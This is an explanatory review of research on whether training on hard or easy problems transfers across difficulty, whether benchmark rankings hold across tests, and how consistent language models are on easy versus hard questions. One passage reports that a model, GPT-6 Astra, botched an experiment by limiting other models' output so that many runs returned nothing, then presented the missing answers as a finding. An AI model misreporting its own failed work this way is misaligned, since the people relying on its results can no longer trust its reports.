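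Developers can reduce forgetting by continuing to train on easier tasks. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) kept training a walking robot on terrain from every stage of the curriculum reached so far, and reports that this prevented serious forgetting. A system learns little from easy tasks while it passes them 99% of the time, because only 8% of groups of eight attempts then include both passes and failures. If its success rate slips to 90%, 57% of groups include both, and training starts to correct the skill again. A system that practises only in the hardest environment gets no correction for skills it never needs there.

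## Does training a language model on hard problems help it with easy ones?

Xi and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error, and practice on hard tasks made them better at easy ones in all ten comparisons. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports much less encouraging results for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce the correct answers to a chosen set of questions.

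### Ten levels of difficulty

The researchers took six datasets from a public leaderboard, where thousands of language models had already answered the same questions.

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| BBH | 23 kinds of reasoning task | 5,250 | 4,354 |
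| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MuSR | Puzzles about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

They estimated each question's difficulty with Rasch's model and divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. The difficulty order hardly depended on which models they used. When they repeated the estimate with a random quarter of the models, the rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.998. Newer models not used in the estimates also did worse in the harder bins.

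The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each copy of a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. The score is the change in accuracy from the same model before fine-tuning.

Gains were largest in difficulty bins close to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest questions improved on other easy ones, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half of the dataset. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins scored lower on easy questions than the untrained model did. On ARC, training on any bin changed very little. GSM8K was a partial exception, since Qwen models trained at one level improved moderately at others, but Llama models mostly didn't.

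BBH's bins probably differ in more than difficulty. If some of its 23 kinds of task are much harder for models than others, the hardest bins will contain different kinds of task from the easiest ones. The drop on easy questions could then come from training on the wrong kind of task. GSM8K has only one kind of problem, which may be why the Qwen models did better there, although that can't explain the Llama results.

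Some of the bins are also very small. The researchers excluded two other datasets from their main results because the models seemed to learn nothing from fewer than 55 training questions per bin. MuSR has only about 76 questions per bin and ARC 117, so small changes on those datasets are weak evidence against transfer. The results for MMLU-Pro and BBH, which have about 1,200 and 525 questions per bin, deserve more weight.

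The researchers also conclude that we can't assume a model that does well on hard benchmarks will do well on easy ones. But their main experiment tests only whether training on hard problems improves results on easy ones. A model that shows no improvement may already have been answering most of the easy questions correctly.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Many earlier studies measured difficulty by human-assigned labels, such as school grade, or by features such as the number of steps in a solution. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compared these with the difficulty estimated from models' answers. The table gives some of the highest and lowest rank correlations. Most of the others were between −0.3 and 0.3.

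| Dataset | Human-based measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Length of question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Length of answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

One question in ARC's hardest bin is a third-grade question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong. By contrast, a postgraduate question about making thin films by "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering" was among the easiest in its dataset. The correct option mentions short, intense pulses, so a test-taker who knew nothing about thin films might guess it from the technique's name.

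These correlations don't directly show how far people and models find the same questions hard, because none of the measures is a human failure rate. A long question, for example, may be easy. The MATH questions also all came from the highest of that dataset's five difficulty levels, which removes most of the variation in human-labelled difficulty. And a weak correlation across individual questions can still accompany a clear trend on average. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* found that models' accuracy fell as questions got harder by nearly every human-based measure it tried.

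### Four studies from 2024

In 2024, two groups of researchers reported that easy training data was nearly as good as hard data, a third preferred hard data, and a fourth found that training worked best when the training data was about as difficult as the test.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* measured how much of the benefit of hard examples a model could get from easy ones:

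share recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none).

If a model scores 50 with no examples, 58 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, the easy examples produce 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, tested on hard questions, estimates of this share ranged from about 70% to 100%. In the main experiments, the researchers put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four datasets.

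Some of those estimates were very uncertain. The share recovered on ARC was 96% when the researchers sorted questions by grade, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, it was 72% with a margin of 93 points, which is almost no evidence. When the researchers also tested the models on easy questions, hard examples worked better than easy ones on some datasets and worse on others.

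In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues used competition maths problems that people had sorted into five difficulty levels. They fine-tuned models on solutions to either the three easiest levels or all five, then tested them on 500 problems spanning all five levels. On the better of two training sets, the larger model scored 32.2% after easy training and 35.4% after training on all five levels. The smaller model scored 30.0% and 31.4%.

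Sun and colleagues had more success with evaluators, which are models that judge whether a solution is correct. An evaluator trained only on easy problems was still useful for judging attempts at hard ones. The larger model reached 52.5% when an evaluator chose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. Training with rewards from an evaluator also helped the smaller model reach 34.0%, and they report that this kind of training could beat methods that used answers from all five levels. Their general method also uses hard questions without answers, so only the human guidance is limited to easy problems.

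*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* summarises the other two studies. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used human judgements of difficulty and found that hard data improved models' consistency across similar questions of different difficulty more than easy data did. Consistency is a different measure from accuracy, so this doesn't directly contradict a finding that average accuracy on easy questions did not rise.

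In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) estimated the difficulty of questions from models' answers, using the set of models whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgements. After fine-tuning, models did best on questions about as difficult as their training data.

### Rewards for solving the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, argue most strongly for training on hard problems. They used GRPO, which rewards a model's better attempts at a problem. To measure difficulty, they had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times before training. They then trained copies of each model for the same number of steps on the easiest tenth of the problems, the middle tenth, the hardest tenth or a random tenth. The table shows the gain on GSM8K's test set, in percentage points.

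| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time, but it beat training on a random selection by only 1 to 5 points. The clearer result is that the easiest problems were a poor choice for three of the four models. The hardest tenth also gave the best results on a task of tracking objects as people swap them, sometimes by a larger margin, but that dataset had only 125 training problems, so each selection contained about twelve.

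Pikus and colleagues tested the models on questions of every difficulty together, so it isn't certain that they improved on the easy ones. The hardest tenth of a similar test can't account for a gain of 34 points, but five attempts are too few to separate that tenth from problems that are almost as hard. In a sample of 1,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B had a success rate below 25% on 409, or at most one success in five attempts. Improvement on problems like those could explain nearly all of its gain.

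Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B copies on 15 much harder competition problems, giving each copy eight attempts per problem. Only the copy trained on the hardest tenth beat the original model, but it solved just one more problem, six instead of five.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Source of difficulty ratings | Training | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | People | Imitation, examples in prompt | Hard |
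| Pikus and colleagues | The model before training | Reward | Hard |
| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* | People, smaller models | Examples in prompt, imitation | Easy nearly as good as hard |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Imitation, reward | Easy nearly as good as all levels, sometimes better |
| Ding and colleagues (2024) | Models chosen to agree with people | Imitation | Matched to the test |
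| *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* | Thousands of models | Imitation | Matched to the test |

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* suggests that the results conflict partly because of who judges difficulty. If human labels are a poor guide to what models find hard, question sets labeled "easy" and "hard" will contain much the same mix of difficulty for a model, which would then learn about as much from either. This is a good explanation for some of the success of easy data in 2024. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* also reports good results with difficulty ratings from smaller language models. And Pikus and colleagues rated difficulty by a model's own failures, yet found a large advantage for hard data.

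The size of the gap in difficulty explains more, because ten bins separate the easiest and hardest questions from the moderate ones, which a two-way split averages together. A 2024 experiment had already hinted at this. Researchers gave Llama 2 school science questions as examples before testing it on college questions. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit of college-level ones, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Both sets of results fit a pattern in which transfer weakens as the gap widens.

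Pikus and colleagues found easy data much worse than hard data on the same test, which a wide gap doesn't explain. The difference probably comes from the learning signal, because GRPO provides none when every attempt at a problem gets the same result. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest tenth produced both successes and failures, compared with 34.1% on the hardest tenth.

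Llama-3.1-8B is a useful check on this explanation because it started out much worse at GSM8K. Even when trained on the easiest tenth of problems, it had a mix of successes and failures on 20.9% of steps, and the advantage of training on the hardest tenth instead shrank to 4 points.

Imitation doesn't need such a mixture, but its results depend heavily on what the copied answers contain. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained models on simple planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Training improved performance on the complex problems when the models learned from rewards or written-out reasoning, but not when they learned from final answers alone.

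Transfer between the ten bins may be weak partly because some datasets give only final answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* shows sample answers for ARC and BBH that are a single letter or word, while GSM8K's answers include the working. A model that copies the working might learn a method it can use on other problems. This fits the Qwen models' better results on GSM8K, but again doesn't explain the Llama models' results.

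The answer also depends on the comparison. Suppose a model gets 50% of easy questions right before training, 58% after training on hard questions and 62% after training on easy ones. A researcher could correctly report that training on hard questions helped, or that it helped less than training on easy ones.

Models also differ widely in how much room they have to improve before training. The main 2024 experiments used a version of Llama 2 that had not been specially trained to follow instructions. It solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples and 56.2% after seeing eight. Much of that gain probably came from learning what sort of answer to give, which easy examples can show as well as hard ones. The models in the ten-bin experiment had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from this.

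Imitation can even make such models worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions to MATH problems lowered the scores of all seven models, so the researchers replaced many of the solutions with correct ones that models had written. Sun and colleagues had noticed that the original solutions skip many steps and are hard for a language model to imitate. Copying the dataset's answers may therefore partly explain why BBH scores fell below the untrained model's. The pattern across bins is safer evidence, because it shows that some training sets led to higher scores than others on the same questions.

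Differences in the gap between hard and easy questions, and in how the models were trained, seem to explain most of the conflict. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train one model on the same ten bins with several methods, including rewards and written-out reasoning, and report its scores on the easiest questions separately. Existing studies change several of these things at once.

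### Learning from a stronger model

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which the difficulty of the problems barely matters. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answer to a problem, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token (a word or piece of a word). Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. The student therefore gets feedback throughout its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

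In one experiment, student models were trained on about 8,000 problems from either GSM8K or the hardest part of DeepMath, a collection of advanced maths problems. The two groups' final average scores on six maths tests differed by less than two points. Both groups improved a lot, but they generally scored lower than student models trained on an equally large, more varied mixture.

GSM8K is far easier than the hardest DeepMath problems, so a large gap in difficulty can't be harmful under every kind of training. Even problems that the teacher never solved in four attempts were about as useful as those it always solved. Li and colleagues think the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems.

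The result also suggests that the variety of the training problems matters more than how easy or hard they are, as may have been the case for Wu and colleagues' simulated drivers. But the six maths tests came mostly from competitions. They show that training on easy problems helped with hard ones, and offer little evidence on whether training on advanced maths also helped with grade-school problems.

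The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of problems. Students learned best from a teacher that had started as a copy of the same model and was then trained further. One 7-billion-parameter student ended up much weaker after learning from an unrelated teacher than from a related one, even though the unrelated teacher was better at maths. With related teachers, practice on maths problems improved the students' programming nearly as much as practice on programming problems did.

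### One procedure in three forms

Lin and colleagues compared changing a problem's difficulty with changing its form. Their planning problems list the steps of an everyday task, how long each takes, and which must come before others. The model must work out the shortest possible time for the task, assuming that any number of steps can happen at once. This is the duration of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

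The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph (a list of points and the connections between them), and as the input to a computer program. The same procedure solves all three forms. The researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one form and tested them on all three.

Models usually became good at the form of problem they had practised, but those trained on graphs or code generally did little better on problems in ordinary language, and sometimes did worse. One model trained on graphs was given a problem about a first fishing trip, in which buying a rod and buying bait could happen at the same time. It added up the times of all the steps and answered 85 minutes. The correct answer was 80, the time taken by the longest chain of steps. The model had practised finding the longest chain in graphs but did not use that method here.

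Results in other subjects were similar. A small Qwen model trained on maths problems in ordinary language solved 40.5% of new ordinary-language problems, while a copy trained on code versions solved 24.0% of those. For physics, the figures were 47.5% and 28.0%.

Adding steps to a planning problem hindered transfer much less than changing its form from graphs to words. When Lin and colleagues trained models only on the simpler problems, three of the four training methods improved results on more complex problems in the same form. This is easy-to-hard transfer, so it doesn't prove that training on complex problems would help with simple ones. There is also no common unit for comparing the size of the change in difficulty with the size of the change in form.

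Putting a graph problem into words seems to act as a difference in kind, even though the procedure and the correct answer stay the same. Solving a worded problem seems to require recognising the procedure as well as carrying it out, and practice on graphs mainly trains a model to carry it out. A model that already does this well but rarely recognises the procedure would gain little from more practice on graphs. A model trained on the most complex graphs could therefore still fail a simple worded problem.

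If that's right, people who choose training data should worry less about whether it is hard enough and more about whether it includes the forms in which users will present their problems. Li and colleagues found that practice on maths could improve programming, so differences in kind aren't always a barrier. But their student models had a related teacher model that could already program, while Lin and colleagues' reward-trained models had to discover the connection between the two forms themselves.

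Still, the model could use what it learned from graphs on worded problems, but only after it had practised on some of those too. A small Qwen model that trained on graphs for 40 steps and then on ordinary language for 40 solved 78.2% of worded problems. A copy that spent all 80 steps on ordinary language solved 69.8%, and one that trained on ordinary language first and graphs second solved 43.1%.

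## Do rankings on one benchmark hold on another?

Someone who uses a benchmark to choose between two finished models relies on the ranking claim, that the model that does better on the benchmark will also do better on other tests and at real work. The longest record of evidence on this claim comes from image recognition, where researchers competed on a single benchmark for most of the 2010s.

### A second ImageNet test

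ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle. By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same 50,000 test images for years, and some of the apparent progress might have been specific to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected new photographs from Flickr, paid workers to mark which ones showed each category, and chose 10,000 that workers had accepted about as often as the original images.

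Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, but the order of the networks barely changed. The top network on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed near the bottom. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the newer networks really were better. The swaps at the top don't mean much, because the margin of error around 72% is about 0.9 points with 10,000 images.

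The fall in accuracy depended on a small detail in how the researchers chose the photographs. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that nearly all workers had accepted, accuracy rose slightly above the original level. A benchmark score could therefore change by more than ten points without any change in the networks.

### The straight line and its exceptions

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted 16 ImageNet networks to 12 other image collections, including pictures of food, birds and aircraft. When they retrained each whole network on the new pictures, the correlation between its ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy elsewhere was 0.96. It was 0.99 when they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. But some common training techniques slightly raised ImageNet accuracy while making that output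 much less useful for other collections, so a network with a small lead on ImageNet could do worse elsewhere.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested networks in new settings without retraining them. They plotted each network's accuracy in the familiar setting against its accuracy in the new one, on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line. Changing a network's design, the amount of training data or the length of training mostly moved it along the line. Researchers can use the line to predict another network's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the familiar one, but they first have to test enough networks in both settings to draw it, and a different setting may have a different line.

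Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships, for example with some kinds of artificial damage to images and with microscope slides of tissue from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to rely on different features of the images and found cases where the classifiers that did better in the familiar setting did worse in the new one.

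Suppose one hospital's slides of diseased tissue happen to have a darker stain. A classifier that relies on the darkness of the stain will gain accuracy there and lose it at a hospital where darkness is unrelated to disease. Ordinary training might produce classifiers that all rely on the stain to a similar degree, and this trade-off would then be hard to see by comparing them. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models they selected.

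*Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested networks on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as finding disease on cassava leaves or eye damage from diabetes. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. The more encouraging 2019 paper, which Kornblith also co-wrote, used 12 datasets that consisted mostly of web photographs, much like ImageNet's.

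Networks usually kept the same ranking when the new test contained fresh photographs gathered in the same way, other collections of web photographs, satellite images from later years, or wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Rankings held less reliably on images with some kinds of artificial damage, images from new hospitals, and practical tasks whose images differ greatly from web photographs. A plausible explanation is that the same visual cues remain useful in the first group, even if they work less well, while the shift in the second group can change which cues are useful.

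Both the 2021 and 2023 studies used satellite and wildlife images, so the subject of the pictures can't fully explain why their findings differ. Miller and colleagues (2021) compared results on one set of wildlife photographs with results on another, while Fang and colleagues (2023) compared results on ImageNet with results on other datasets.

### One score from many benchmarks

*Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compares how language models rank on 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Rankings therefore carry over between categories almost as well as within them.

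In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used this agreement to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They used item response theory's two-parameter model, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. They fitted every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have taken the same test, because the tests that suited the first are too easy for the second, but the method can still compare them through models that took both older and newer tests. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark with a steep slope will probably saturate quickly, meaning that the best models will all soon score close to the maximum. A benchmark with a shallower slope separates models over a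 wider range of capability.

This formula assumes that a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a poor fit would be evidence against that assumption. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, which then combined 39 benchmarks, predicts individual scores very well. But in Epoch AI's correlation data, the median rank correlation between the index and a single benchmark is 0.90, while the lowest is 0.46. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs.

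### How much the general factor explains

Factor analysis allows for the scores having more than one dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to popular benchmarks, while *CogBattery* (2026) gave models a set of cognitive tasks and compared the results with people's. Epoch used principal component analysis.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Dimensions | Variation in the first |
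|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 popular benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | 1, plus a borderline second | About half |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Cognitive tasks | 2 | 39% |

Even at 75%, models can rank differently on different benchmarks. In the analysis of 156 models, every benchmark's loading (its correlation with the general factor) was above 0.76. Squaring the loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, so the factor explained at least 58% for every benchmark. More specific skills and chance account for the rest, which is up to 42% on the benchmark with the lowest loading.

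The number of dimensions depends on which tests researchers include. *CogBattery* found two dimensions with its full set of measures but only one with 12 main measures. The second dimension was also small, with an eigenvalue of 2.22 compared with about 1.82 for randomly shuffled data.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found a single factor when it kept only factors with eigenvalues above 1. It also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, which was not in the factor analysis. That low correlation might be due to chance, since some correlations in the paper come from as few as five models.

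*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between language models' scores on different tests. They couldn't get an acceptable fit by sorting the tests into separate abilities. A general factor plus a second factor, which combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge, fit better.

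The general factor could partly measure model size. In *CogBattery*, the first dimension correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Bigger models tend to be better at most things, so a study that includes both very small and very large models will find a strong common factor. That factor may help much less in choosing between two very large models.

### What remains after the general factor

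Epoch AI looked for a pattern in the scores that the general dimension doesn't explain, and the next component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or builds a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

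This component is only borderline significant, and Epoch had to fill in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may hide real differences between models and make the general dimension look stronger. But a similar split appeared with newer models that were not in the analysis. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall index of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so a buyer who chose between them for programming by overall index would have picked the weaker model.

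Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. On a task that no developer had thought to work on, the ranking should still hold in the deep world, but there would be little reason to expect that in the contingent one.

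Epoch takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that models haven't practised, but outsiders rarely know what a model has practised. Cognitive tasks designed for people come closer to this. The smaller first dimension in *CogBattery* fits the contingent world, but it isn't conclusive because it comes from different models and different kinds of test.

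The hardest test is not necessarily the best one for ranking models. Of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's general component, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest weight, at 0.30. The hardest tier of FrontierMath had the lowest, at 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the easier tiers. Epoch did the analysis after Google released Gemini 3, when few models could solve many of the hardest problems, so the low weight fits Ndzomga's rule for choosing tasks.

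### Old and new models in one correlation

Suppose researchers give eight models a hard exam and a set of office tasks. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Year | Hard exam | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 12 | 19 |
| B | 2023 | 15 | 14 |
| C | 2024 | 31 | 38 |
| D | 2024 | 36 | 33 |
| E | 2025 | 55 | 61 |
| F | 2025 | 58 | 52 |
| G | 2026 | 79 | 85 |
| H | 2026 | 83 | 78 |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.90, but almost all of that agreement comes from newer models being better at both, which a buyer in 2026 already knows. In every year, the model that scored higher on the exam did worse on the office tasks. The correlation drops to 0.60 for the four newest models and to −1 for the two from 2026.

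Epoch AI warns that including models of very different ability can make rankings in its own data look more consistent across benchmarks. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those on other benchmarks. The image-recognition studies have the same weakness, since AlexNet and the best networks of 2019 were seven years apart.

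The data are also patchy. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* starts with 577 models and 50 benchmarks from Epoch's collection, but Epoch could compare only 15 of those benchmarks after requiring every pair to share at least five models. With only five models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance.

A strong correlation can also leave a lot of uncertainty about individual scores. Suppose models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.9 with an overall index. Predictions of those scores from the index will then have errors with a standard deviation of 25 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, two models with the same index will differ by about 12 points on the test, on average.

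### Epoch's test on its own work

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch compared leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders checked each result against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 65% means the work met 65% of those requirements. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task to a model.

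In that round, published in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who did that would have to redo the experiment, no matter how many other requirements the work met.

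Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch published on November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

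In the example with a correlation of 0.9, two models that tie on the index would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time, so the 17-point gap observed here doesn't refute the idea of a general factor. But a buyer with work like Epoch's would have missed an apparently large difference by looking only at the index.

The gap might be partly due to chance, because there are few tasks. The October round had five categories of work. Suppose there were one task in each, and Fable's lead averaged 17 points with a standard deviation of 20 across tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its average lead on similar tasks would run from −8 to 42 points, so Fable might have no real lead. If the standard deviation were only 10, the interval would run from 5 to 29 points. A small test can therefore establish a difference if one model is consistently better, but the average alone doesn't show how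 consistent the lead was.

All six models failed every task, which strengthens the evidence that those tasks are hard for current AI but adds little evidence about the rest of Epoch's work. Even on tasks of the same kind, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, a score of zero passes partly reflects how it chooses tasks.

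Another test of practical work ranked the two companies' models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though the paper calls it "bad at software engineering". Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, while Epoch chose work that its own staff do. Both choices are reasonable, but the choice of tasks affects which model ranks first.

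A buyer choosing between two close rivals for a particular job can test both on a sample of its tasks. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 11 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true average lead of 17 points. Detecting a 5-point lead with the same probability would take about 125 tasks.

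## Can an AI system pass very hard tests and fail easy ones?

A buyer deciding which jobs to trust a model with needs to know whether one that solves a hard problem can also solve an easier version of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* with 732 pairs of questions. They took easy questions from existing tests of maths, programming and following instructions. GPT-4 wrote harder versions, which people then selected and corrected.

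The harder question in each pair requires everything the easy one does, plus something more. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the easy question is how many bedrooms there are. The hard question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

Yang and colleagues' consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question, given that it solves the hard one from the same pair. If P is the chance of success on a single attempt, then

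consistency = sum of P(easy) × P(hard) / sum of P(hard),

with both sums taken over all the pairs. Suppose there are only two pairs. In one, a model solves the hard question 90% of the time and the easy one 99% of the time. In the other, it solves them 10% and 50% of the time. Its consistency is (0.99 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.10), or 94%, although it averages only 74.5% on the easy questions. The second pair barely counts because the model rarely solves its hard question.

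The table shows each model's accuracy on easy questions, followed by its consistency.

| Model | Programming | Instructions | Maths | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.5, 88.1 | 84.2, 91.8 | 96.2, 96.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.9, 84.3 | 86.7, 94.4 | 94.9, 96.9 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.1, 85.5 | 87.7, 93.4 | 96.5, 96.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2, 61.9 | 48.3, 84.2 | 48.6, 67.2 | 71.1 |

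GPT-4 Turbo did best, but even after solving a hard question it would fail the easy version about one time in 13. In maths, knowing that it had solved the hard version raised its expected success on the easy one by only 0.6 points, because it solved 93% of the hard questions anyway. For the much weaker Llama 2 13B, the same knowledge raised expected success by 19 points.

These scores may be too high, because the easy questions were public and some models had probably seen them in training. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. *FormInv* (2026) uses a related measure on newer models but replaces the harder version with a rewording. It counts the theorems that a model judges correctly in their standard wording but incorrectly in at least one equivalent wording. More accurate models tended to change their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.57.

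### Looking for a range without errors

A user could work around a model's inconsistency if the model never failed below some level of difficulty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a level in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as reformatting text, and rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail it.

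Larger models and models with extra training in following instructions gave more correct answers. But GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on even the easiest questions. The only exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers instead.

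Zhou and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar mistakes by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by other models. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the mistakes are.

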